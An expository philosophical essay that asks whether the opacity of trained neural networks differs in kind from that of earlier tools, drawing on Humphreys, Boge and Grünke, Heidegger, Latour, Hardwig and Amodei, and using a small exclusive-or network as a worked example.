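# Is the Opacity of AI Different from the Opacity of Earlier Technologies?

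## What the black-box argument says

The black-box argument is mainly about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns its behavior from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The people who build such a system often cannot explain how it gets from a given input to a given result. Proponents infer from this that AI is different in kind from earlier technologies, and some also infer that nobody should rely on it.

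An obvious reply is that people have always used tools they couldn't explain. Few elevator passengers, for example, could describe how the brakes work. Whether that reply works depends on who lacks understanding, and of what, and writers disagree about both. Some hold that AI is one more tool whose workings have become hidden. Others hold that its opacity is new in kind. Still others, more suspicious, attribute the opacity largely to corporate secrecy and to rhetoric that makes the systems sound more mysterious than they are.

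A black box is a system that someone knows only by its inputs and outputs. The phrase came out of radar work in the Second World War and passed into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby gave it a chapter in his 1956 textbook, and the philosopher Mario Bunge turned it into a formal theory in 1963. In that tradition, treating something as a black box is often a choice. Software testers still make that choice when they feed a program inputs and check the outputs, even though they could read the source code. In the argument about AI, the phrase has a stronger meaning, because engineers do look inside the system and still can't say how it works.

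### Three ways a tool can be hidden

A touch typist doesn't notice the keyboard. It is *hidden in use*: its skilled user stops noticing it while working with it. Nothing about the keyboard is mysterious. A technician could take it apart and explain every piece, and the typist will notice it again the moment a key sticks. (Bruno Latour's "blackboxing", the process by which a technology fades from view because it works, is a close relative.)

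When a manufacturer keeps the recipe for a glue secret, the glue's working is *withheld*, meaning that somebody knows it, or could find out, and does not disclose it. The glue is not hidden in use, because a beginner who sticks two fingers together notices it, and it is not a puzzle to its makers, because the company's chemists understand it.

A phone app that sorts photographs by the faces in them can be opaque in another way. If it runs on a trained network, its engineers may be unable to explain how it tells one cousin from another. The app is then *opaque to its makers*, and it would remain so even if the company published everything it has on the app and the user checked every picture.

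Each of the three can therefore occur alone, and they can also pile up. An office worker may have stopped noticing a chatbot after a year of daily use, while the company that sells it guards the details and its engineers can't explain its answers. There is one wrinkle. Nobody can keep back an explanation that nobody has, so when a product is both withheld and opaque to its makers, the two words apply to different facts about it: the company holds back its training data, say, and lacks an account of what the training produced. (Jenna Burrell, who also counts three forms of opacity, cuts the matter differently; one of hers is the technical illiteracy of the public.)

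### Opaque to whom, and when

Most philosophical discussion of opacity starts from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. The paper is about computer simulations. In the narrow sense given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that explores the approximate behavior of a mathematical model step by step. Humphreys's definition of opacity applies to any kind of process. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if and only if, at t, there is some epistemically relevant element of the process (roughly, one that matters for knowledge) that X does not know. One unknown element is enough to make the process opaque, and Humphreys leaves it to the reader to construct "partial" and "full" versions of the definition.

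He adds a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X, by its nature, could not come to know all of the relevant elements. This impossibility is practical. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, reads it as depending on limits of time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce what is impossible to know.

Both notions of opacity are relative to a person, and the plain one is also relative to a time. A network may be opaque to an engineer in March but not in June, after she has spent the spring working it out, and it may be opaque to her customers throughout. To check a claim that AI is opaque, we therefore need to know who it is opaque to and, for plain opacity, when. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. Zednik gives the example of a system that estimates the risk of a bank loan. The teller who types in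 an applicant's details has to know what kind of entry goes in the income field and which output to pass on to the back office, while the engineer who maintains the system has to know what happens in between.

Humphreys thought that a new kind of opacity appeared in the 1940s, when scientists first ran simulations on electronic computers. Before then, he argued, theoretical science could not automate the route from theory to application in a way that made parts of it completely inaccessible to people. A simulation has so many steps, and runs them so fast, that no person or group can in practice go through them. If he is right, trained networks did not introduce this kind of opacity, which is about eighty years old.

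In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that the definition has problems however one interprets the "relevant elements" of a simulation. If the elements are large, such as the state of a model climate at each date, a scientist may well know them all, since they appear in the output, and then the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart also discusses an earlier proposal by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek to fix the definition by treating the run of the program as a justification of its result, which is opaque when nobody can check the steps by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow and proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise.

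Checking the steps and understanding the outcome sound like nearly the same thing. A very small neural network shows that they aren't.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the products together with one further number (the "bias"), and usually passes the sum through some simple function. These numbers, biases included, are the network's *weights*. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example, borrowed from an earlier textbook, with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two units in the middle and one output:

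$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$

$h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$

$y = h_1 - 2h_2$

The expression $\max(0, z)$ keeps $z$ if it is positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise. (In the textbook the output goes through the same function, which changes nothing for the inputs below.) If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
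| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, for instance, the inputs add up to 2, so $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 1, and the output is $2 - 2 \times 1 = 0$. The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or".

Nine weights specify the whole network: four 1s on the way into the middle units, biases of 0 and −1, then 1 and −2 on the way out, with a final bias of 0. Which of them makes it an exclusive-or network? The −2 looks promising, because if one changes it to −1 the last row comes out as 1 and the network computes ordinary "or" instead. But consider a different network:

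$g_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$

$g_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$

$y = g_1 + g_2$

It gives the same four answers, and there is no −2 anywhere in it. The function belongs to the weights in combination, and quite different combinations will do. (Claude Shannon had shown something similar for electrical circuits: for any pattern of outward behavior there are indefinitely many possible insides.)

The simplest type of unit outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is greater than 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. As Jurafsky and Martin recount, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of this type can compute exclusive or. To do so, the unit must output 0 for the input (0, 0), so $b \le 0$. It must output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these two inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, hence $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$. The unit therefore also outputs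 1 for (1, 1), but exclusive or requires 0.

There is nevertheless a good explanation of the first network. The unit $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on, and $h_2$ is 1 only if both are on. So the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. Somebody who knows this understands the network in a way that somebody with only the nine numbers does not, although the numbers already fix every fact in the explanation. A clerk could check the arithmetic in all four rows, find it correct, and never notice the pattern. The network would be completely transparent to him by the check-it-by-hand standard, but he still wouldn't know what it does.

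Even in a case this small, the explanation needs some care. When both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. "Exclusive or" correctly describes both networks on the four inputs in the table but does not specify their outputs for any others, so someone who had tested only those four cases couldn't tell the two networks apart.

### Four things one may know

It is now possible to pull apart four pieces of knowledge that the phrase "knowing how it works" tends to lump together.

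The first thing one may know about a network is its architecture, meaning which units there are, how they connect, and what function each applies. The second is the training procedure, meaning the examples and the rule by which a program adjusts the weights. The little network has no training procedure, since Jurafsky and Martin stipulate its weights. Real networks are trained with an algorithm called backpropagation. The program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one, passes the error backward through the layers, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. The third is the resulting weights. The fourth is the *learned function*, which is what the trained network computes, described in terms a person can follow. In the example, "exclusive or" plays this part.

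The makers of a network usually have the first three. Zednik points out that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but usually don't decide the weights' final values, so they don't wholly determine how the system solves its problem. They can read the values afterward, but he notes that they are often the first to ask for further explanation. The values don't satisfy them partly because the weights interact in nonlinear ways and partly because what a network has learned often doesn't correspond to individual weights. A deep network may represent some abstract property of its training examples, and knowing this would explain far more of its behavior than knowing any one weight.

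With nine weights, the step from the third kind of knowledge to the fourth takes a few minutes. Current models are much larger. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, or "parameters", according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). That is about 300 billion times as many as in the example. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take nearly 89,000 years. The model activates only about 104 billion at a time, but reading those would still take about 3,300 years. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model of that size, and the company puts its October successor, K3.1 Pro, in the same "3T-class", according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

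Moonshot released all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights to the public on 26 July 2026. Anyone with enough storage can download them, so if people don't understand something about K3's learned function, it cannot be because the company is withholding the weights.

### The argument, step by step

The argument usually turns up in pieces. What follows is a reconstruction, and no particular author should have to answer for the wording.

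1. Relying on a tool is justified only if someone understands how it yields its results.
2. For earlier tools, someone did.
3. For trained neural networks, no one does.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that the opacity of AI is different from that of earlier technologies. Premises 1 and 3 imply that relying on AI is unjustified.

The word "someone" in the first premise matters because few people would accept the premise with "the user" in its place. Nearly everybody who has ever taken a pill or boarded an aircraft would violate it. "Someone" must also include groups, since there may well be no single engineer who understands a whole airliner. Humphreys compares computation with scientific work divided up so that no one person follows all of it, and says that the opacity of computation has a very different source. Somebody understands each part of the divided project, but a long computation has steps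 that nobody ever looks at.

The argument is easiest to get wrong at the phrase "how it yields its results." The third premise is false if the phrase refers to the architecture, the training procedure or the weights, because the makers know all of these. It could be true only of the learned function. The second premise must then meet the same standard, which is that somebody could describe, in terms a person can follow, what the earlier tool was doing to produce its results. If the standard were lower for a steam engine than for a network, the difference between them would come from the change of standard. The standard can also be too high. Ashby remarked that even a bicycle is a black box if one wants to know about the forces between its atoms, and by that standard nobody has understood any tool.

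Simulations challenge the second premise because they predate AI and, according to Humphreys, nobody can follow the steps between their inputs and outputs. A defender of the argument can answer that somebody wrote down the equations a simulation solves, and so knows what it computes even if the individual steps can't be checked, whereas nobody wrote down an equivalent for a trained network. That answer seems fair, but it gives up the claim that AI is the first technology with steps no human can follow. The argument then depends only on the claim that nobody specified the function the network learned.

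The two conclusions are also less closely connected than they seem. Someone who rejects the first premise can still believe that AI is opaque in a new way, but deny that this makes it unfit to rely on. Someone who rejects only the second premise loses the contrast with earlier technology but must still conclude that relying on AI is unjustified, as is relying on every older tool that nobody understood. Most people would rather reject the first premise than give up those tools. Without the third premise, neither conclusion follows.

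Each premise has opponents. Durán and Formanek deny the first. According to Beisbart, they argue that simulations can produce knowledge despite being opaque. Their position, computational reliabilism, allows us to trust a process if we have evidence that it is reliable. Doubt about the first premise is older than computers, and Humphreys himself calls it a long-standing question whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens between its input and its output. Those who regard AI as one more hidden tool deny the second premise, arguing that the makers of earlier technologies often didn't understand them either. Those who trace the opacity to secrecy and rhetoric deny the third, because they think somebody knows the relevant facts or could find them out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the learned function from a network's weights and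 internal activity, can accept that the third premise is true now, but they are trying to make it false. Those who hold that AI's opacity is new in kind accept the second and third premises but can disagree about the first.

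## The view that AI is one more hidden tool

Some writers argue that the opacity of AI is nothing new, because people have always lived among tools whose workings they couldn't see, and trained networks are just the latest. They base this on the experience of using tools, the way societies divide up knowledge, and what scientists know about their own measuring instruments. The first two arguments are more familiar, but they concern users, and nobody who makes the black-box argument denies that users are ignorant. Only the third concerns makers, so only it could refute the premise that someone understood earlier tools.

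### Hammers, canes and probes

The idea that a good tool goes unnoticed during use goes back to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger observed that a carpenter who is hammering well is aware of the job, not of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape. If the head works loose, he notices the hammer itself, as a faulty object. In 1945 the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar observation about perception. A blind person who is used to a cane notices only the curb at its tip, not the cane.

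The American philosopher Don Ihde liked the example of a dentist's probe. A dentist who draws a steel probe across a tooth feels the roughness at the tip, not the steel between her fingers. The probe lets her find cracks too fine for a fingertip, but it doesn't transmit the tooth's warmth or wetness. So a user can stop noticing a tool while it still affects which things she perceives.

People can stop noticing elaborate equipment too. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) describes Paul Bach-y-Rita's research on devices that let blind people use touch in place of sight. In one version, they wore a camera that drove an array of vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After a little practice, those who controlled the camera themselves could judge the number, size and position of objects at a distance and reach for them. They normally stopped feeling the vibrations. Some could feel them again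 by deliberate effort, but then they no longer perceived the objects.

Albert Borgmann, a philosopher of technology, described how machinery can be hidden from its users without any skill on their part. A family with a wood stove has to chop wood, lay the fire and learn how the stove burns. Central heating gives them the same warmth from machinery in the basement. Borgmann called this pattern the "device paradigm" in his 1984 book. A device, in his sense, consists of a commodity (here, warmth) and the machinery that supplies it. As devices improve, the commodity gets easier to obtain and the machinery becomes more hidden. Engineers can even replace the machinery completely, and the family needn't know as long as the warmth keeps coming. A chatbot fits this description, since a company can swap the model behind it without changing the text box.

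In Borgmann's stove example, heating engineers can still understand the system even if its users don't. His complaint was about what people lose when they no longer have to tend the fire. Heidegger's carpenter, likewise, could explain hammers when he wasn't using one.

Philosophers who study tool use call a tool "transparent" when its user stops noticing it. In *Varieties of transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart (2021) point out that calls for more transparent AI are widespread although it is quite unclear what the word means, and that in some debates it means seeing *through* a device. Someone who demands a transparent credit-scoring system usually wants to see how the system works. A black box could be transparent in the tool user's sense and still hide how it works.

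Wheeler distinguishes the two senses and says that neither implies the other. A mechanic may perfectly understand a broken machine that everyone notices, while a machine that works so smoothly that nobody notices it may be impenetrable inside. Knowing that a tool is hidden in use therefore doesn't help us determine whether it is opaque to its makers. If Wheeler is right, even a perfect analogy between the hammer and AI would not affect the black-box argument.

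### Does anyone stop noticing a chatbot?

Much AI is hidden in use, although the analogy with earlier tools is imperfect. Readers of a feed see the posts but not the AI system that decides which appear at the top. Autocorrect fixes typing errors without the writer noticing, until it makes a mistake such as changing a colleague's surname. Ihde called people's relation to such technology a "background relation" and gave domestic heating as an example.

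Chatbots are different, because a person who asks one a question has to attend to its answer. Wheeler thinks a device is much more likely to stay visible if its user talks to it, as people do with Siri or Alexa, than if it projects information into her field of vision, where she might take it in without noticing its source. Ihde used the term "alterity relation" for dealing with a machine as though it were another party. Andrada and colleagues' list of everyday uses of AI includes self-tracking devices, which monitor people's health, mood and exercise, and online sources of emotional support, such as the companion chatbot Replika. A tracker can count steps for months without its wearer thinking about it, whereas a companion chatbot that its user didn't notice would be failing at its purpose.

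Habit does make AI more like a hidden tool. Someone who has drafted letters with a chatbot every day for a year may think only about the letters, but she still reads what it writes and sometimes argues with it.

Some AI, moreover, has no user to be hidden from. In the 2023 essay *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler distinguishes systems that work in close coupling with a person from autonomous ones, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which normally operate without a human user. Nobody wields an autonomous weapon the way a carpenter wields a hammer, so Heidegger's description barely applies.

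The more serious difference is in how the tools fail. Someone using a hammer will notice if its head is loose, but someone using a ranking system or a classifier may have no way to tell that anything has gone wrong. Wheeler illustrates this with research from 2013 by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on a network that had learned to sort pictures into cars and non-cars. They changed pictures of cars by amounts too small for the unaided eye to see, and the network classified the results as non-cars. Designers can add such pictures to the training set, but Wheeler suspects that with limited time this will often just move the problem elsewhere. His larger worry is that networks classify things differently from how their users would. If such a network worked inside a wearable assistant that its owner had stopped noticing, it could gradually change how she classified other people, and she might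 not find out until it had already done harm.

A carpenter who inspects his faulty hammer sees the loose head and understands why it failed. An engineer who inspects a network that has mistaken a car for something else sees a great many numbers, all the same as when it classified cars correctly. Noticing a tool in Heidegger's workshop is most of the way to understanding it, but an engineer who notices the network still has to work out why it failed.

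Wheeler advises designers to sometimes resist the urge to make smart devices unnoticeable. He contrasts Muzak with ordinary music. The Muzak corporation piped flattened arrangements of popular tunes into workplaces to keep productivity steady, and it wanted employees to hear them without listening. Ordinary music draws attention even when nothing has gone wrong. Wheeler wants some AI to be like ordinary music, or like the spoken directions of a map application, which a driver notices and can question while she goes on driving. This would help with devices that are hidden in use, since a user can only question a verdict that she notices. It wouldn't tell her or anyone else how the device reached that verdict, though.

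### Success and trust

A whole society can also stop noticing how a tool works. The French sociologist Bruno Latour wrote in 1999 that technical work becomes invisible through its own success. When a machine runs well, or scientists regard a fact as settled, people look only at what goes in and what comes out. He concluded that "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become." On this account, if AI were the most successful technology of its time, we would expect it to be the most opaque too, for the same reason that earlier technologies became opaque.

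A breakdown can reverse the process. In Latour's example, an overhead projector fails in the middle of a lecture, technicians gather around it, and the audience remembers that it contains lenses and a bulb and that people are employed to keep it working. When sociologists in this tradition "open" an electric car, they find lithium mines and corporate strategy as well as batteries. Opening a chatbot in the same way would presumably reveal data centers, chip factories and the people who label training examples.

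In Latour's account, a technology's success hides work that somebody did. A historian can recover the design of the projector because a designer once worked it out, and she could recover the choice of a network's architecture and data in the same way. But she could not recover a description of the function the network learned, because nobody ever wrote one. A program adjusted the weights, and if they now compute something a person could describe, that description has yet to be discovered. Blackboxing can't explain why the learned function is opaque, because it explains only how people lose sight of an explanation they once had.

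In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig discussed reliance on experts rather than machines. He described a particle physics paper with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone. Each had to rely on work they could not fully check, which Hardwig thought was normal and rational. He argued that if Anna has good reasons to believe that Ben has good reasons to believe a claim, then she has good reasons to believe it herself, even if she doesn't know Ben's reasons and couldn't follow them if he told her. A person who insisted on understanding everything before relying on it would know less than people who didn't.

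This refutes any version of the black-box argument that requires each user to understand her tools, but not the version that requires only that someone understand them. On Hardwig's principle, Anna's reasons are good only because Ben has reasons of his own, or at least because she has good grounds to think he does. If a trained network produces the claim "this scan shows a tumor", Anna can defer to the engineer, but the engineer can't explain which features of the scan led to the output. He may have a record of how often the network has been right, and that could be a perfectly good reason to believe the result. But it is a different kind of reason from the one a radiologist could give, and Hardwig's argument doesn't settle whether it is enough.

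The blog essay *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) takes the continuity view to its extreme, arguing that every box is black. It cites a remark by Peter Wang, the head of a software company, that medicine already supplies black boxes, since anyone who takes a pill is betting on the odds of a cure against the odds of complications. It also draws on Ranulph Glanville, a theorist of black boxes, who held that what people call knowledge of a thing's inside is a description of how its inputs and outputs have corresponded so far. Complete knowledge would require knowing how the thing responds to every possible interaction with its surroundings, which nobody knows except in trivial cases. The essay therefore recommends that people make much less of the phrase "black box."

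Glanville may well be right that all knowledge of mechanisms is partial. But if a pocket watch and a language model are both black boxes because nobody knows everything about either, the term no longer distinguishes anything, and we need another way to say that a watchmaker knows what each wheel is for. The pill is a better example, since the people who make it may not know how it works.

### What physicists didn't know about their detector

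Boge and Grünke (2019) make the most careful case about makers in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, where they ask whether any kind of opacity is unique to machine learning or to computer simulation. They add *fundamental* opacity to Humphreys's two notions, opacity at a given time and *essential* opacity. A process is fundamentally opaque if no agent of any nature can ever know everything relevant about it.

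They also write the levels as formulas. Let $R(i,X,t)$ mean that a piece of information $i$ about the process $p$ is relevant to person $X$ at time $t$, and let $K(X,i,t)$ mean that $X$ knows it then. Apart from an extra term for the person's nature, the formulas are:

$O(p,X,t) \leftrightarrow \exists i\,[\neg K(X,i,t) \wedge R(i,X,t)]$

$O_e(p,X) \leftrightarrow \forall t\,\exists i\,[\neg K(X,i,t) \wedge R(i,X,t)]$

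$O_f(p) \leftrightarrow \forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,[\neg K(X,i,t) \wedge R(i,X,t)]$

Each line adds a quantifier to the one before. (A caution: the formulas speak of what people never know, while the definitions in words speak of what they *can't* know, which is stronger. Read literally, the last formula would make a pump fundamentally opaque if the alloy of one washer mattered and nobody ever got around to testing it. Boge and Grünke clearly don't mean that, so it's safer to go by the words.)

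To separate the levels, they use Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence with human abilities enormously extended. The demon could read any program and carry out every step, so a process that is opaque only because humans are slow and short-lived isn't opaque to the demon. By this test, both simulations and the training of networks are only *contingently* opaque, because their opacity comes from human limits.

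Boge and Grünke take their examples from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and from related research on particle collisions. About a million lines of code can be relevant to a full ATLAS simulation, and translation into machine instructions may multiply that by a hundred, so no one will ever read it all. Boge and Grünke still think the physicists understand the simulation fairly well. People wrote each part on purpose, usually from a physical model, and the roughly 250,000 lines specific to ATLAS simulations come with some 70,000 lines of comments. Automated tests check the parts separately and together, some of them daily. The physicists also know where two stages of the simulation might produce the same event twice, and they have a procedure for discarding the duplicates.

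A trained network is a harder case. Boge and Grünke discuss one that the computer scientist Pierre Baldi and colleagues built in 2014 to distinguish signs of a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from ordinary collisions that leave the same debris. It had five hidden layers of 300 units each, so a signal could take about 2.4 trillion ($300^5$) routes through them. The network learned from 2.6 million simulated collisions. Given fairly raw measurements, it did better than shallower networks that also had the quantities physicists normally calculate from them, such as the masses of short-lived particles. The physicists gained accuracy but lost some insight into which relations between the measurements mattered.

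Boge and Grünke attribute this to more than size. Researchers repeatedly intervene to tune a simulation, whereas a network in training adjusts its own weights, sometimes over tens of thousands of passes, and the finished weights don't reveal the steps that led to them. Boge and Grünke call this opacity "induced by the method" and say it differs in kind from the opacity of a simulation. They argue, however, that it resembles an older kind of opacity, that of instruments.

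Their evidence is the insertable B-Layer, a new innermost layer of pixel sensors that engineers installed in the ATLAS detector in 2014. To work out a charged particle's path from the sensors' signals, physicists have to allow for the material it crossed. Although their own collaboration had installed the layer, they didn't know exactly what material was where, so they used collisions to find out. When a photon or a hadron (a particle made of quarks) hits matter, it can produce new particles whose tracks lead back to the point of impact. The ATLAS physicists reconstructed such points in data from 2015 and compared them with simulations. The result was a kind of X-ray picture of the layer that showed even the capacitors on the sensor modules. Their estimates of how reliably they could reconstruct particle tracks then became more certain. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge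 Generation in Science*, concludes that until that study, it was opaque how far imperfections in the material were altering the signals.

In a later summary in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge makes the claim about makers more general. He writes that even manufacturers typically know only up to a point how their instruments work in detail. Much of their knowledge consists of rules of thumb, measurements and practical experience, and the uncertainty grows when parts from different firms have to work together. Boge finds the same pattern in machine learning, where developers adopt many algorithms because they do well on benchmarks or simply because they work. Programmers also rely on ready-made mathematical functions that the computer evaluates only approximately, using methods the programmers may never have examined.

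This argument counts against the premise that someone understood every earlier tool, and it succeeds under Humphreys's definition. One relevant unknown is enough to make a process opaque, so the detector was opaque to its makers and so is the network. But the definition does not distinguish between kinds of unknowns. The makers of the B-Layer knew what it was for, how a pixel sensor registers a passing particle, and why a layer close to the collisions would help, but they lacked an exact inventory of the material. The makers of a network are in nearly the opposite position, because they know the exact value of every weight but cannot explain how the parts produce the result.

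The pixel detector shows that AI isn't the first technology whose makers have gaps in their knowledge of it, but not that makers have relied on a tool without knowing its *working principle*. Boge's remark about rules of thumb suggests that some have, but showing this would require actual cases from the history of technology.

Boge and Grünke mention another case that comes closer. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact, without a rigorous justification. Freeman Dyson supplied one, and Feynman admitted privately that he had never thoroughly understood Dyson's proofs. The inventor of the tool didn't understand why it worked, but the case still fits the premise, which refers only to "someone", because Dyson did.

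### Kaminski's objection

According to Boge, the philosopher Andreas Kaminski holds that a device by itself isn't genuinely opaque, since one could in principle inspect every aspect of it. On his view, real opacity appears only when technology and mathematics become entangled, as in computer simulations. If he is right, old instruments and modern computation don't belong on a single scale of opacity.

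Kaminski and Schneider developed the point with simulated crash tests, which Grünke discusses at length. A thin-walled metal tube buckles under load. The equations start out simple, but how the tube buckles is very sensitive to its exact shape and material. To solve the equations, engineers divide the tube into small elements and raise the load in steps, and the size of the elements and a setting of the stepping method also affect the result. According to Kaminski and Schneider, no expert understands from the inside how these equations behave. With a difficult proof, at least the mathematician who found it can follow it.

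Boge replies that the claim about devices is "only half right", because measuring instruments behave in uncertain ways that matter to the results, and researchers have to keep reassessing these uncertainties and reducing them where they can. Grünke's chapter, a revised version of the joint paper, argues that the engineers who run the crash tests have at least partial insight into the simulation, because they know which settings influence the outcome and can vary them to find out by how much. He compares those settings with the material in the B-Layer, which physicists also came to understand by testing.

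The reply about instruments seems right as far as it goes, but Boge and Kaminski are arguing about whether one can find out everything about a device, and AI makes that look like the wrong test. A trained network is among the easiest to inspect of the things discussed so far, because anyone who has the file can read its weights. If full inspection were enough for understanding, networks with public weights would be among the best-understood machines. Yet Boge says that even in quite small networks, which one could in principle inspect, it isn't clear at first what the individual units contribute. In this respect a network differs from both Kaminski's device and the ATLAS detector.

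### Patterns without explanations

Examples of Boge and Grünke's remaining level, fundamental opacity, are the hardest to find, with or without AI. They suggest one candidate from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which a particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal. They also speculate, while stating that they have no final verdict, that machine learning involves its own fundamental opacity, which they call *model-opacity*. When a network detects a pattern in data, the physics behind the pattern may remain unknown even to someone who knows everything about the network.

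An experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) shows how one can learn which quantities a network uses, and the limits of the method. They trained a network on simulated collisions to recognize a hypothetical new particle. Then they reweighted the data so that the mass physicists reconstruct from the collision products no longer carried any information. When the simulated particle interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed matter, the network's score fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, so it had evidently been using the mass. When the particle interacted only with left-handed matter, the score stayed above 0.6 until the physicists also removed the information in a second quantity, related to the angles at which the products flew off. But they knew which quantities to try because they had put the particle into the simulation themselves. Boge and Grünke point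 out that with real data from an unexplored range of energies, no procedure would supply the list of candidates, and even Laplace's demon might be unable to produce one.

Even this, they argue, has happened without AI. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of four lines in the light of hydrogen fit a short formula,

$\lambda = B\,\dfrac{n^2}{n^2-4}$

with $n$ = 3, 4, 5 and 6 and $B$ about 364.5 nanometers. For $n = 3$ this gives 656 nanometers, the red line. Balmer could predict the lines and had no idea why the formula held. Physicists had to wait for Niels Bohr and the early quantum theory, nearly thirty years later.

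The comparison is a good one, but it shifts from tools to nature. Balmer's formula wasn't opaque, since anybody could read it and work it out on paper. Nobody understood hydrogen, however. A Bohmian particle isn't a tool that somebody made either. Grünke's chapter concedes a "partial shift in focus" here, which Kaminski had pointed out to its authors, because Humphreys was talking about scientific procedures such as running a simulation. So all three levels occur without AI, if one accepts the candidates, but the top-level examples concern nature. They don't support the idea that the makers of older tools were in the same position as the makers of networks.

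Boge and Grünke themselves also note a difference on the side of AI, which is that one could have asked Balmer what led him to his formula, but they saw no way to ask a network for the intuitions behind its discovery. Language models have since become able to answer such a question in fluent prose, though the answer may not describe what went on inside the model. Boge later concluded that the difference is larger than the joint paper allowed. Grünke reports in a dissertation footnote that Boge had developed a more fine-grained view on which machine learning may be special after all. In 2022 Boge argued in print that machine learning has a new dimension of opacity, which concerns what the machine has learned from its data.

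## The view that AI opacity is new in kind

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that people outside AI are often alarmed to learn that its makers don't understand how their own systems work. He thought they were right to be alarmed, because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so his claim includes his own company's products.

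Amodei bases the claim on a contrast with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line, or a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, because a person programmed it to. When a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built." A gardener picks the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but doesn't decide where each twig goes. Similarly, developers pick the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these.

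Something can be grown and still be easy to understand. A real estate agent who fits a straight line to the prices and floor areas of a hundred houses doesn't choose the slope, because a procedure finds it from the data. But if the slope is 200 dollars per square foot, she knows what that number means. Boge makes a similar comparison with traditional statistics, where a parameter usually has a clear meaning, such as the most probable value. So the saying is incomplete. Besides the fact that nobody wrote the function a network computes, people can't read that function off the numbers that training produced.

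In a footnote, Amodei concedes that people understand many systems, natural and artificial, in principle but not in detail. He lists economies, snowflakes, cellular automata, human evolution and the development of the brain. Most of these don't count against a claim about technology, because nobody made them. But people did make cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule about their neighbors. Even a very short rule can produce patterns that its inventor can't foresee, so people had already made things that they understood only in principle. Amodei can still say that few people rely on a cellular automaton to do a job. His comparison with growing a plant or a bacterial colony is a bigger problem for the claim, because farming and brewing are very old technologies.

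Recent evidence better supports the claim that AI's makers do not understand it than the claim that this lack of understanding is unprecedented. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every company building the most advanced models had a team trying to figure out what its own AI was doing. The companies would be unlikely to pay for these teams if they already knew. But aircraft manufacturers also pay people to find out why a part cracked, so the existence of these teams does not show that AI is opaque in a new way. Showing that requires comparing AI with earlier technologies, and Amodei's essay compares it only with software, a small and recent part of the history he invokes.

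### From the hammer to the neural network

In *More than a tool*, Vacura (2025) makes a longer comparison, sorting technologies into five stages by how they mediate between people and the world. The stages are in historical order, though older ones survive alongside newer ones.

| Stage | What the technology adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It extends a limb | Hammer, stick, dentist's probe |
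| 2 | It changes the direction or size of a force | Lever, pulley, gears |
| 3 | It has its own source of power | Steam engine, crane, traditional car |
| 4 | It has its own control system, made of rules | Industrial robot, expert system |
| 5 | It runs on a large neural network | Language model |

(He adds a sixth stage for conscious machines, which he regards as hypothetical.)

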